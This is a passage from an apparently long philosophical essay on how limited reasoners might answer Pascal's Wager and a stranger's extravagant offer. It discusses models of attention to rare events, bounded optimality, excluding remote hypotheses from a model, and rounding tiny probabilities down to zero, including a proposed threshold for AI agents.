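Suppose the two probabilities really are equal, at 10⁻¹² each. Walking on is now worth 1,000 units, because the other being might exist, and paying is worth 995. The passer-by should therefore refuse to pay. But if 1 unit of investigation would reveal which of them exists, if either does, he could collect the reward in both cases, which is worth about 1,999 units. So even when the probabilities cancel exactly and he has no reason to pay, investigating is worth about 999 units more than walking on.

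### Preparing for rare events

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) gives a more detailed model of how people with limited attention should treat unlikely possibilities. In the model, an agent must plan today for two situations that could arise tomorrow, normal times and a rare event. The agent is unsure of the best action in each and can process only κ bits of information before committing to a plan. Each bit devoted to a situation halves the typical error in the action planned for it.

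The best division of attention depends on three things: how likely each situation is, how costly mistakes are in it, and how uncertain the agent is about what to do. Multiply these together for the rare event, then divide by the same product for normal times, and call the result S. The attention that the rare event should get is

κ/2 + (log₂ S)/4,

except that it cannot fall below zero or rise above κ.

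Suppose the agent has 4 bits, the rare event is a thousandth as likely as normal times, and the agent is equally uncertain about both:

| Cost of a mistake in the rare event, relative to normal times | Bits for the rare event | Bits for normal times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 0 |

The top row supports the reply from limited agents. When mistakes are equally bad in both situations, an agent with so little attention should ignore the rare event completely. If mistakes in the rare situation are a million times worse, the agent should think only about that event.

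The stranger's offer fits the model only loosely, because the passer-by has a yes-or-no choice and the model assumes that losses grow with the square of an error. But suppose that the stranger's story is a trillionth as likely as ordinary life, and that a mistake about it is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as bad as a mistake about ordinary life (the ratio of 10¹⁵ to 5). The passer-by should then devote 3.9 of his 4 bits to the stranger's story. If the stranger promised ten times as much, the passer-by should devote all 4 bits to it.

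Maćkowiak and Wiederholt wanted to explain why people who handle normal times well can be badly unprepared for disasters. Whenever an agent divides attention between normal times and disasters, the best division equalizes the expected loss from mistakes in each, multiplied by its probability. If a disaster is a thousandth as likely as normal times, the average loss from mistakes will therefore be a thousand times as large in the disaster. They give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the staff had to vent a reactor after the earthquake and tsunami cut the power, but the emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity.

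The company's management also had limited liability, which capped its losses. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that, when the situations are otherwise alike and the protection isn't too generous, such a cap makes an agent prepare even less for the rare event. The agent plans worse for that event, so the cap is more likely to apply when it happens. In *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), they describe the agents in such crises as "consciously unprepared".

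A cap on losses affects attention much as a ceiling on utility does, but it may not justify inattention. The cap limits the managers' losses but not the harm to people who live near the reactor. Under assumptions that Maćkowiak and Wiederholt consider reasonable, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would want the managers to think more about the rare event. The same question applies to a passer-by who puts a ceiling on utility, since the limit may be on how much the outcome matters or only on how much of it he would bear himself.

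### Deciding how much to think

All these calculations also take effort, so the old objection to Icard's formula returns: deciding how much to think is itself a costly decision.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, her options are amounts of money. But she could also deliberate before choosing an amount, so a fuller description of her options includes ways of deliberating. She could spend time choosing among those too, which adds another level, and the same argument applies again at that level.

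The regress does not always make the total cost infinite. If the first investigation costs 1 unit and each further level costs a tenth as much as the one below, all the levels together cost about 1.1 units. If every level cost 1 unit, the total for an endless series would be infinite. But the stranger's offer is worth about 1,000 units before costs, so the passer-by could go through several hundred levels and still gain overall.

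Even the first few levels are too difficult to work out exactly. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), Russell and Wefald recognised that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Yet programs that consider only the immediate benefit of each computation have outperformed programs that don't reason about their computations. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) proposes an algorithm that learns an approximately optimal way to choose computations. So an agent can often improve its thinking by reasoning about it, as long as it accepts an imperfect answer.

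Philosophers and economists have tried to stop the regress in principle. Thorstad describes a model by Barton Lipman (1991) in which the ascending series of decision problems eventually converges on a limit that contains every option for acting and deliberating. The agent takes the best option there, which settles everything below. Thorstad objects that such a problem, often reached only after uncountably many steps, is very unlike anything a limited person faces. Jon Elster (1983) suggested that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and settle for an option that is good enough. But a person can also deliberate about what counts as good enough, so Thorstad thinks the regress continues. (His own solution is to judge actions and the thinking behind them separately.)

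Whichever solution is right, the regress gives no reason to refuse the stranger rather than pay him. It shows that people must sometimes act without first deciding how much to think, and refusing and paying are both actions.

### Ending the regress with a habit

The most practical reply is that people have habits. A person who never listens to strangers with fantastic offers doesn't have to decide whether to listen to this one. Icard quotes the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people increase the number of important things they can do without thinking. Whitehead compared thinking to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments.

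Habits are also compatible with expected utility theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the theory specifies which act to choose, not how to arrive at it. Suppose someone can turn left, turn right, or calculate which is better and then turn that way. If calculating uses up valuable time, immediately making the better turn generally has a higher expected utility than calculating first, because calculating leads to the same turn with less time left. A habit that reliably produces the better turn is therefore a way to maximise expected utility without spending time on the calculation.

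So a habit can end the regress, but the passer-by still needs the right one. "Always pay" is as easy to follow as "always refuse" and does better against the stranger's offer.

In real life, though, a habit has to cover many cases at once, and this gives refusal a better defence. Suppose that of every 1,000 requests the passer-by receives, one is the stranger's and 999 come from ordinary swindlers who ask for 5 units and promise 1,000. If he thinks one in a thousand of these swindlers will pay up, each of their offers loses him 4 units in expectation. Always paying then loses him 3,996 units on the swindlers' offers and gains him 995 on the stranger's. He does better to refuse everyone, even though he should accept the stranger's offer if he considered it separately.

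This is probably the best argument for ignoring the stranger that relies only on the cost of thinking, but it needs two further assumptions. The first is that the passer-by can't easily tell the offers apart. But the stranger says he is promising a quadrillion units and not a thousand, so the passer-by could make a habit of refusing small promises and paying for enormous ones, which takes hardly any more thought. The second is that the reward stays at 10¹⁵ units. If the stranger promised 10¹⁸, always paying would gain almost a million units per thousand requests, even after the losses to swindlers.

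### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian turn the choice of a habit into an exact standard, which they call bounded optimality. They compare it with three other ideas of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always acts at once to maximise expected utility, which no real agent can do in a complicated world. A "calculatively" rational agent eventually works out which act would have been best when it started, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. A "metalevel" rational agent chooses its computations optimally, but choosing them takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

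Bounded optimality applies to whole programs instead of single acts or deliberations. Take a machine M, all the programs *l* that can run on it, and a set of environments E that it might face, each with a probability p(E). The score of a program is

V(*l*) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when M runs *l* in E),

and a bounded-optimal agent runs a program with the highest score. Slow thinking lowers the score through its consequences. A chess program that searches for the perfect move until its clock runs out, for example, scores badly because it loses.

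As with Icard's formula, the regress doesn't arise, because the machine doesn't have to find its own best program. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. The number of possible programs is finite (2 to the power of about 67 million), so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

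The best program is known in some simpler cases. Suppose a machine has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and an expected reward, and each second of delay reduces the reward by a fixed amount. The best program then runs the single procedure with the highest expected reward after that reduction. If there is a fixed deadline instead, the best program runs whichever procedure has the highest expected reward among those that finish in time.

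A machine that meets the stranger might have three procedures. Refusing immediately earns a reward of 0, paying immediately earns 995, and investigating earns about 1,000 minus a penalty of 1 for the time it takes. If the time penalty is fixed, the bounded-optimal program investigates. If the stranger will leave before the investigation can finish, the bounded-optimal program pays him at once. A time limit never makes refusal the best program, because paying is just as quick and earns more.

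A smaller or slower machine is no better at resisting the Wager. If it can recognise the offer and hand over 5 units, then for a large enough reward, some program that pays will score higher than every program that refuses. If memory is so scarce that a rule for dealing with the stranger would displace a more useful one, he only has to promise a larger reward. If the possible environments include unlimited rewards, as in a St. Petersburg game, several programs may have infinite scores. A finite list of programs is certain to contain a best one only if every score is finite.

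Russell and Subramanian mention in passing that utilities have a finite range, but they do so to explain why a machine cannot keep incurring the same time cost forever, not to answer Pascal. A low enough ceiling on utility would let the best program ignore the stranger, no matter how powerful the machine is, just as it lets the passer-by do so.

The designer must also supply the list of environments and their probabilities. If the list includes an environment in which the stranger is genuine, with a probability of 10⁻¹², the best program has to take it into account. If the designer leaves that environment out, a program that walks on saves 5 units in every environment that remains, so it scores higher however much the stranger promises.

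## Leaving remote hypotheses out of the model

Leaving the stranger's promise out of the decision protects the passer-by better than subtracting costs does. If he considers only ordinary outcomes, paying is worth −5 and walking on is worth 0, whether the stranger promises 10¹⁵ units, 10³⁰ or an infinite reward. But Pascal's argument works only if God's existence has a probability above zero, and the usual support for that premise is regularity, the principle that no coherent hypothesis should get probability zero.

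### The case for regularity

Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, presents two arguments for regularity before rejecting it. One starts from human fallibility. David Christensen points out that even someone who has never made a mistake balancing a checkbook should not be certain that such mistakes never happen. The passer-by's eyesight, memory and reasoning can also go wrong, so he should not be certain that the stranger lacks hidden powers. This argument rules out a probability of zero, but it gives no reason to choose 10⁻¹² over 10⁻⁴⁰, and at 10⁻⁴⁰ an offer of 10¹⁵ units is worth almost nothing.

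The other argument, which David Lewis made in 1980, is that anyone who starts by giving a hypothesis probability zero, and then learns by conditionalising, will never believe it whatever the evidence. Conditionalising means multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the stranger lifts the town hall into the air, which is 10¹⁵ times likelier if he is genuine than if he is a fraud. A passer-by who started with a probability of 10⁻¹² that he is genuine now has odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour, but one who started at zero is still at zero.

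Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, finds a gap in this argument. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the evidence, so conditional probability is undefined when the evidence had probability zero. On other definitions, including Karl Popper's, such evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability above zero. Also, an event with probability zero may still be possible. If someone throws a dart at random, the chance that its centre lands exactly on the board's middle line is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, yet it could land there.

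The dart example does little to support the passer-by, since the middle line has such a small chance only because it is one of infinitely many equally likely lines. But Easwaran also suggests in a footnote that people may reasonably judge bets with extremely large payoffs partly by something other than expected utility. If so, the passer-by's refusal to pay doesn't show that he gives the promise no chance.

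### Too many possibilities

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that finite beings cannot make extensive use of probabilities, because the work grows too fast. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, explains that updating one of n beliefs with the equation Harman relied on takes about 2ⁿ additions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a robot with opinions about only 50 unrelated propositions. Each proposition doubles the number of possible worlds, so the robot needs a separate probability for each of 2⁵⁰ worlds, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

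In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard. A fast method that worked in every case would also provide fast methods for a huge family of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades, so most computer scientists doubt that one exists. According to *Probabilistic Inference*, part of a textbook on AI, it is also NP-hard to guarantee an approximate answer within a fixed error of less than 0.5, even though someone who always answered "one half" would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

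These results concern the worst cases, and ordinary beliefs are usually easier to handle. Millgram's beliefs about his corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only through whether the newspaper it sells him is genuine. Once he settles that, he can ignore the rest of what he knows about the store. A Bayesian network exploits this by recording only direct dependencies. If each of the robot's 50 propositions depends directly on at most two others, 200 numbers are enough to describe its opinions.

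Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this kind of structure makes inference feasible. They show that approximation alone does not guarantee feasibility, because finding a set of beliefs close to the most probable one can be as hard as finding the most probable one. Approximate methods run fast and perform well only on problems with a suitable structure.

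Regularity is also demanding because it applies only to coherent hypotheses, and limited reasoners can't always tell which those are. Hardly anyone could work out in ten seconds that 82,717 is 181 × 457, and therefore that it is incoherent to suppose it is prime. Sturgeon makes a similar point in *When Epistemic Models Misfire* about a truth of logic that would take a normal person days to understand. The standard theory requires immediate certainty about it, which may suit an ideal reasoner but not an ordinary one.

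So people cannot keep a probability for every coherent hypothesis, but the passer-by may still be able to keep one for the stranger's promise. In a network with few connections, a 51st proposition adds at most four numbers to the existing 200, and of the things he cares about, the promise bears directly only on what happens if he pays.

### Dennett's robots

Harman thought people could avoid the explosion by reasoning with plain beliefs instead of probabilities. Greco replies that they would still face the frame problem of working out which of the countless facts about a situation to think about. He quotes a parable by Daniel Dennett (1990) about three robots.

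The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, without realising that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side-effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after that robot has established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot knows to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb goes off while it is listing thousands of them.

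None of the robots uses probabilities. So any agent, whatever its beliefs are like, needs a way to pick a few questions worth answering.

### Greco's two stages

Greco concludes that thinking has two stages. In the first, an agent reduces a problem to a small world, a simplified model that includes only some of the possibilities. Nobody yet has a good account of how people do this, so he treats the first stage as a black box. In the second, the agent reasons with probabilities inside the small world, at least approximately as the textbooks recommend.

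Greco's example is a poker player deciding whether to call a bet. She considers which of the 52 standard cards her opponent might hold and leaves out the coherent possibility that he holds an "earl of quills". Greco argues that she still gives probability 0 to all such strange cards together, even if she gives each one no probability rather than zero. The possibilities in any probability model must have a total probability of 1, so "none of the above" has probability 0.

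To respect regularity, she could add a catch-all for whatever she hasn't thought of and give it a probability of 1 percent. But she would have to say what calling the bet would be worth if the catch-all is true. The passer-by would have the same trouble, because he has no basis for guessing how paying compares with walking on in circumstances he hasn't imagined. If he guesses that paying is 1,000 units better, a 1 percent catch-all adds 10 units to the case for paying, which is more than the price. If he guesses that paying is 1,000 units worse, the catch-all subtracts 10 units.

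Greco adds that a catch-all would not fully satisfy regularity anyway. In the player's table, she wins the pot if she calls with the better hand, but her opponent might be so angry that he shoots her. To exclude every such surprise, she would have to describe each possibility in so much detail that her world was no longer small.

Greco therefore thinks the test of open-mindedness is whether people are ready to change their model, not whether they keep a little probability for every possibility. This also answers Lewis, because someone who sees the town hall rise can go back and build a new model that includes benefactors. Greco admits that his account of open-mindedness is vague, because it depends on the unexplained first stage.

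Greco doesn't discuss Pascal's Wager. The closest he comes is a footnote reporting Alan Hájek's objection that regularity makes the expected utility of every option infinite or undefined, since some coherent hypotheses involve gambles with infinite expected utility. Leaving those hypotheses out avoids both that result and Pascal's conclusion. But Greco's argument concerns what limited people can manage, and he sets aside whether an ideal reasoner should obey regularity.

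### Small worlds and live options

Greco takes the term "small world" from Leonard Savage, who asked in 1954 how far people should follow the proverb "look before you leap". Someone who followed it to the extreme would choose a policy for the rest of their life in every detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He held that people have to confine themselves to small problems, and he doubted that there were sharp general rules for choosing them.

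Savage also recognised that a sure consequence in a small world is usually uncertain in reality. "Rain spoils the picnic" covers many possible afternoons, some much worse than others. This suggests a test: a possibility can safely be left out if it affects every option about equally. Someone choosing between the park and the beach can ignore meteor strikes, because the chance of one is about the same in both places. In the passer-by's small world, the sure consequence of paying is a loss of 5 units. But if he gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹², the expected value of paying is 995 units, so −5 is a poor summary of what might follow. A Pascalian hypothesis usually fails the test because it favours one action over the others.

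William James drew a different distinction in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* and applied it to Pascal. A hypothesis is live for someone if it strikes them as a real possibility, and dead if they have no tendency to act on it. James thought that the Wager could move only people who already had some inclination to believe in masses and holy water. He imagined the Mahdi, a redeemer awaited by many Muslims, writing to promise infinite happiness to anyone who acknowledged him. The logic would be the same as Pascal's, but the letter would not move James's audience because the hypothesis was dead for them.

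Savage's small worlds vary with the problem. A player who leaves strange cards out of her poker model might include them if she were designing a pack. James's live options vary instead with the person, so someone for whom Catholicism is dead will probably find it dead in every decision. James's distinction helps explain why the Wager persuades some people and not others, but a person's upbringing can make a hypothesis dead without giving them any evidence against it.

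### A hypothesis nobody has raised

Perhaps a being exists who will give 10¹⁵ units to whoever next touches a certain lamp post. Someone who has never thought of this isn't refusing to consider it. If he could touch or avoid each of 20 objects in the street, there are already about a million patterns of behaviour that some being might reward. Nobody can list every such possibility, let alone give each one a probability.

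It is clearly reasonable to leave such possibilities out here. Whether the passer-by should spend time looking for them depends on the value of computation. But leaving hypotheses out doesn't answer the stranger or Pascal, because both have stated theirs.

### A hypothesis a stranger has just stated

After the stranger speaks, the passer-by has the promise in mind and understands it. Including it takes one extra column in his table and one multiplication, so he can't say the work is beyond him.

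Feldman (1989) makes a similar objection in a review of Harman's book. Harman defended simple ways of making decisions, partly because nobody can consider every foreseeable effect of an action. Feldman agrees that people needn't spend much time working out the consequences of ordinary actions. But he says this doesn't entitle them to ignore consequences they have already foreseen.

The passer-by might answer that he leaves the promise out because it is so improbable. But then he has given it a probability and rounded that down to zero, which needs a separate defence.

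The passer-by has a better answer if he appeals to what he has observed. On Greco's account, people should rebuild their model when they meet evidence that it can't accommodate. A model that contains only frauds, jokers and deluded people already leads the passer-by to expect an extravagant promise now and then. He therefore doesn't need to add a benefactor to account for the stranger's speech, just as the poker player doesn't need to add an earl of quills to account for her opponent's claim to have one. If the town hall rises, the old model fails and he needs a new one. This reason for leaving out the promise doesn't depend on its size. It also prevents other people from determining what is in his model, as they could if he added a column for everything he was told.

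This is probably the best defence of leaving out the stranger, but it would also justify some bad omissions. A homeowner who has never seen a flood can explain everything he has observed with a model that has no floods in it, but he should include them because they happen to other people. A rule that includes every kind of event that has happened before would admit floods and exclude benefactors with vast hidden powers. But it would also exclude a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, which has never happened but which many people think is worth guarding against. Keeping the war in the model while leaving the benefactor out requires claiming that the war is much more probable, which again means comparing probabilities.

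### A hypothesis that millions hold

Pascal's hypothesis is harder to leave out of the model than the stranger's. The agnostics he had in mind had heard of God all their lives, and many of them would have given God's existence a probability far above one in a trillion. They also had years to think about it, so they could not blame a lack of time as easily as someone on his way to work.

The number of believers may be evidence too, but its strength depends on how they came to believe. Suppose a person is 1 percent more likely to hold a certain belief if it is true than if it is false. If a thousand people came to hold it independently, their beliefs would together multiply the odds in its favour by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Fewer than 3,000 independent believers would raise a probability of one in a trillion to an even chance. If the others had all copied the first believer, their beliefs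 would together multiply the odds by only 1.01.

Most believers learn their religion from parents and teachers, so a sceptic can reasonably count a million of them as far fewer than a million independent witnesses. Disagreement between religions weakens the evidence further. A sceptic may therefore assign a low probability to any one religion, but doing so involves considering the religion and weighing the evidence. The sceptic can't then cite ignorance, or the difficulty of thinking of everything, as a reason to leave it out of the model.

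### Choosing the model by what matters

Greco leaves the first stage unexplained, but Dennett's robot example shows that a good way of choosing small worlds must take account of stakes as well as probability. The robot can be certain that the walls will stay the same colour, but it should not think about their colour. It should check for the bomb even if there is only a 1 percent chance that the bomb is on the wagon, because an explosion would destroy the robot.

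If it does, a large enough promised payoff can get a hypothesis into the model. The table compares four rules for including a hypothesis. The disaster in the table is the earlier one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million units, which spending 5 units would prevent. It is a familiar kind of disaster.

| Include a hypothesis if | The disaster | The stranger's promise |
|---|---|---|
| It has a probability of at least one in a thousand | Out | Out |
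| It has a probability of at least one in a billion | In | Out |
| Something like it has happened before | In | Out |
| It could change which action is best | In | In |

The middle two rules give the answers most people want. But to use the one-in-a-billion rule, the passer-by must already have judged how probable the promise is, so he is applying a threshold. The rule about past events would leave out nuclear war. The last rule is closest to what the robots needed, but it would keep the stranger's promise in the model.

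A limited agent can't apply the last rule to every hypothesis, because it would run out of time checking each one for relevance, as the third robot did. It must rely on quick cues, which could in principle lead it to consider a ticking bomb but ignore a stranger's promise. But the stranger has already drawn attention to his promise and named the stakes, so the passer-by can see, without searching, that the promise might change his decision.

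*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that many AI systems are also designed to calculate more precisely when more is at stake. Another common shortcut is to count only what happens in the next few steps. A person who looked only ten years ahead would usually leave heaven out of the model, however probable it was. But a 30-year-old who did so would also leave out retirement. If she looks further ahead because being poor in old age would be very bad, she has chosen how far to look based on the stakes, and Pascal can ask her to look further still for the same reason.

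### When a new possibility comes up

Suppose the passer-by begins with two hypotheses, giving 0.9 to fraud and 0.1 to a joke, and then adds a third, a genuine benefactor. A natural rule is to scale the first two down slightly, keeping their nine-to-one ratio, and give the remaining probability to the third, but this rule does not determine how much that should be.

If he had kept 1 percent for possibilities he hadn't thought of, he should divide it among all of them. Giving all of it to the first one someone mentions would make the stranger's offer worth about 10¹³ units. If he divided it equally, the benefactor's share would be too small to justify paying 5 units only if there were more than 2 trillion such possibilities. Nobody knows how to count them, and an equal division would be arbitrary anyway.

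He could also ask what evidence would change his mind. Greco considers the idea that whenever a rational person gives a coherent hypothesis probability zero, some circumstance would lead that person to reconsider it. He finds this promising but does not endorse it, because little is known about how people build small worlds.

A defender of the Wager can also use this idea. Suppose the passer-by says he would give even odds that the stranger is genuine after seeing evidence a trillion times more likely if the stranger is a benefactor than if he is a fraud. Someone who conditionalises would reach even odds only if they had started with a probability of about 10⁻¹², so the defender can tell the passer-by to use that probability now. The passer-by can reply that he would be building a new model and that his response isn't based on any earlier probability. But then it is unclear how he should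 decide whether one miracle is enough or he should wait for ten.

*How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* argues that people who simplify their thinking by treating some things as settled can end up with inconsistent attitudes when they move from one context to another. Suppose the passer-by has paid the stranger and received a written promise, which he can sell. In his everyday model the paper is worthless, so he sells it for 1 unit. The buyer then reminds him that the stranger might be genuine. He switches to a model in which the paper is worth 1,000 units and buys it back for 900. He now has the same paper and 899 fewer units. To avoid such losses while still treating the paper as worthless, he needs a reason for leaving the promise out of his model, and that reason must still hold after someone reminds him of the promise.

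## Treating very small probabilities as zero

Even after someone reminds the passer-by of the stranger's promise, he can also refuse by treating its probability as zero. He can admit that the promise might be true but put its probability at 10⁻¹², which falls below some threshold for counting as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this rule in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bradley Monton revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), where he argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the payoffs.

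In Martin Smith's (2022) *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, an agent following the rule first discards every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 and works out expected utility as usual. With a threshold of one in a billion, the only outcome of paying that remains is the loss of 5 units, so the passer-by walks on. Raising the reward to 10³⁰ units or lowering the stranger's price doesn't change the threshold, whereas a threshold that comes from a ceiling on utility falls with the price.

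The rule is less useful against Pascal's original wager, because it helps only people whose probability for God's existence is already below the threshold. An agnostic who puts that probability at 1 percent still has to count the infinite reward in full.

Monton's main reason for the rule is that each person has only one life, and maximising expected utility may make it very likely to go badly. Kosonen illustrates the worry with a dialogue in which Satan tosses a coin for Pascal. Heads brings paradise, and tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. Satan will repeat the offer up to 20 million times, but he has biased the coin so heavily that the chance of its ever landing heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The paradise is good enough that accepting still maximises expected utility, so Pascal keeps accepting, and humanity almost certainly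 suffers for a billion years.

That is a strong reason to refuse Satan, but a being that could calculate instantly would have the same reason. It also concerns ruinous stakes, whereas the passer-by risks only 5 units.

A threshold also needs a number, and Monton bases his on his own intuitions. In a St. Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on, each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize. Monton would pay $50 to play, so he must be counting about fifty tosses and ignoring the rest. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains that this puts his threshold between 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁵¹, or roughly one in 2 quadrillion. That would exclude Bostrom's mugger, whose promise has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. But the stranger's promise is more than a thousand times too probable to exclude, so by Monton's figure the passer-by should pay. He could raise the threshold to one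 in a billion, but he would need a reason other than wanting to refuse, which his own limits might supply.

### How much precision a norm can demand

Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that norms for practical activities must tolerate some error. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares this to a plan that calls for a board 10.5 cm wide but accepts an error of up to 2 mm. Decision theory guides a practical activity, so Smith concludes that every lottery in every decision has some probability threshold ε above zero, and that a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than ε.

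This principle is weaker than it looks, because ε can differ from one lottery to the next. If a lottery has a finite number of outcomes, we can always satisfy the principle without excluding any of them by picking an ε below the smallest probability. The principle only has to exclude outcomes in lotteries with infinitely many, such as the St. Petersburg game, where some probabilities fall below any ε we pick. The stranger's offer has only two outcomes, so an ε of 10⁻¹³ would satisfy the principle and still leave the passer-by with a reason to pay.

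To justify a larger ε, Smith would have to show that an error of 10⁻¹² is tolerable in this particular decision. He claims that greater precision stops improving people's decisions beyond some point, not that they are incapable of it. A gap of 2 mm is harmless if the board still serves its purpose, and an error of 10⁻¹² is harmless when the prize is $100, since it changes the expected value by a hundredth of a millionth of a cent. When the prize is 10¹⁵ units, the same error changes the expected value by 1,000 units, which is 200 times the stranger's price. Rethink Priorities raises a similar worry, that Smith may be assuming rather than proving that ignoring small probabilities makes decisions no worse.

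### What an estimate costs

Another defence is that working out tiny probabilities takes too much effort. If the passer-by could do it only by watching how often such promises come true, he would need to see about 3 trillion of them, without a single success, to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a trillion. At one per second, this would take 95,000 years. Monton adds that remote possibilities are too numerous for us to give each a precise and well-considered probability, so we do best to ignore them all.

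But someone can use a rough estimate when a precise one would take too much time or effort. Suppose the passer-by knows only that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰. Paying then has an expected gain of between 5 and 99,995 units, so he can decide without a more precise estimate. Treating the probability as zero would put it outside the range he considers possible. The rule also still requires him to estimate, since he has to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

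Monton also says that we should prefer life-changing decisions that we would not question after tiny adjustments to our probabilities. If the passer-by lowered his probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵, his expected gain of 995 units would become a loss of 4. However, the same is true of the earlier 5-unit precaution against a one-in-a-million disaster. If the true chance were one in a hundred million, its expected gain of 95 units would become a loss of 4. In terms of ratios, paying the stranger is the more stable decision, because it would be a mistake only if the passer-by had overestimated the probability by a factor of more than 200, compared with 20 for the precaution.

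### What the evidence can distinguish

Writing for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck offers a better argument, which concerns what evidence can support. She separates known chances from guesses about what the world is like. A fair roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of stopping at 12. But someone who gives a mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his word is only expressing a vague sense that the mugger is almost certainly lying, not a theory that one mugger in a billion is honest.

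In Clatterbuck's view, our evidence lets us distinguish probabilities only up to a certain precision. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance, but not 11 percent from 12. When we can't distinguish two probabilities on our evidence, we may treat them as the same, so we can round 0.50001 to 0.5 and 0.00001 to 0. This makes the threshold for rounding to zero less arbitrary, because it depends on the evidence. It also means that expected utility theory can be correct at every probability, even though people can't follow it below a certain level.

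Suppose the passer-by's evidence shows only that the stranger's probability is between 0 and 10⁻¹⁰. Paying is then worth between −5 and 99,995 units. Clatterbuck draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss (2015), who holds that someone with a range of probabilities may act on any figure within it, and may choose the figure for practical reasons. The passer-by may therefore act on 0, but he may also act on 10⁻¹⁰ and pay.

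Clatterbuck illustrates the difficulty with an asteroid that will destroy humanity. Someone can build a missile whose chance of stopping it is between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Rounding down to 0 seems reckless, so she says that practical reasons favour a higher figure here, because wasting a missile is much less bad than missing a chance to prevent extinction. The passer-by is in the same position, since he loses 5 units if he wrongly pays and 10¹⁵ if he wrongly refuses.

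Clatterbuck answers that rounding down is more reasonable when there are remote possibilities on both sides. For instance, a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer another asteroid towards Earth. If the passer-by knows as little about beings who reward refusal as he does about benefactors who reward payment, ignoring both is at least even-handed. This is a fair defence of walking on, but only if he has no evidence favouring either side. It also only permits him to walk on, since Clatterbuck allows that people in some circumstances should do their best with the vague probabilities they have.

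### The chance that one's own reasoning has failed

In *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), Razdan proposes a threshold for AI agents that would also suit people. He worries that anyone who can promise an unlimited reward can exploit an agent with unbounded utility, getting it to do anything that has a finite cost and so in effect rearranging its preferences. Chalmers had already used this danger to argue for Nicholas Smith's principle in *An offer you can't (rationally) refuse* (2017). Razdan adds a way to choose ε, which he sets at or above the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed through a hardware fault, a hallucination, corrupted software or deception. He suggests this might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system.

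He argues that if a hypothesis is less probable than such a failure, the agent can never have good reason to believe it. Anything that seemed to confirm the hypothesis could also result from the failure, so no amount of evidence would make the hypothesis more probable than the failure. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he calls such a hypothesis dead.

The argument works only if a failure would predict the evidence about as well as the hypothesis does. Suppose the passer-by gives failure a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the stranger's honesty 10⁻¹². The stranger announces that he will lift the town hall into the air, and the passer-by then sees it rise. If the stranger is genuine, this was almost certain to happen. If the passer-by's mind has failed, it might have produced a million different illusions, and if all of them were equally likely, the chance of failure together with this particular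 illusion was only

10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁶.

The stranger is now 10,000 times as likely to be genuine as the passer-by is to be imagining things. Illusion would remain the better explanation only if there were fewer than a hundred possible illusions.

Deception is different, because a trickster would choose the illusion that supports his story. If a deceiver were certain to fake a flying town hall, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for deception would stay a hundred times as high as the probability that the stranger is genuine. But deception is more common than that. If the passer-by thinks that one stranger in a hundred is trying to fool him, Razdan's method gives him a threshold of 1 percent, and he will also ignore the one-in-a-million disaster.

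A hypothesis also doesn't stop mattering just because another is more probable. Suppose that after the town hall rises, the passer-by thinks there is a 99 percent chance that he is deluded and 1 percent that the stranger is genuine. The offer is now worth 10¹³ units before subtracting the price. To offset that, he would need an enormous reason to refuse if he is deluded, but in that case he has no idea whether paying would be better or worse.

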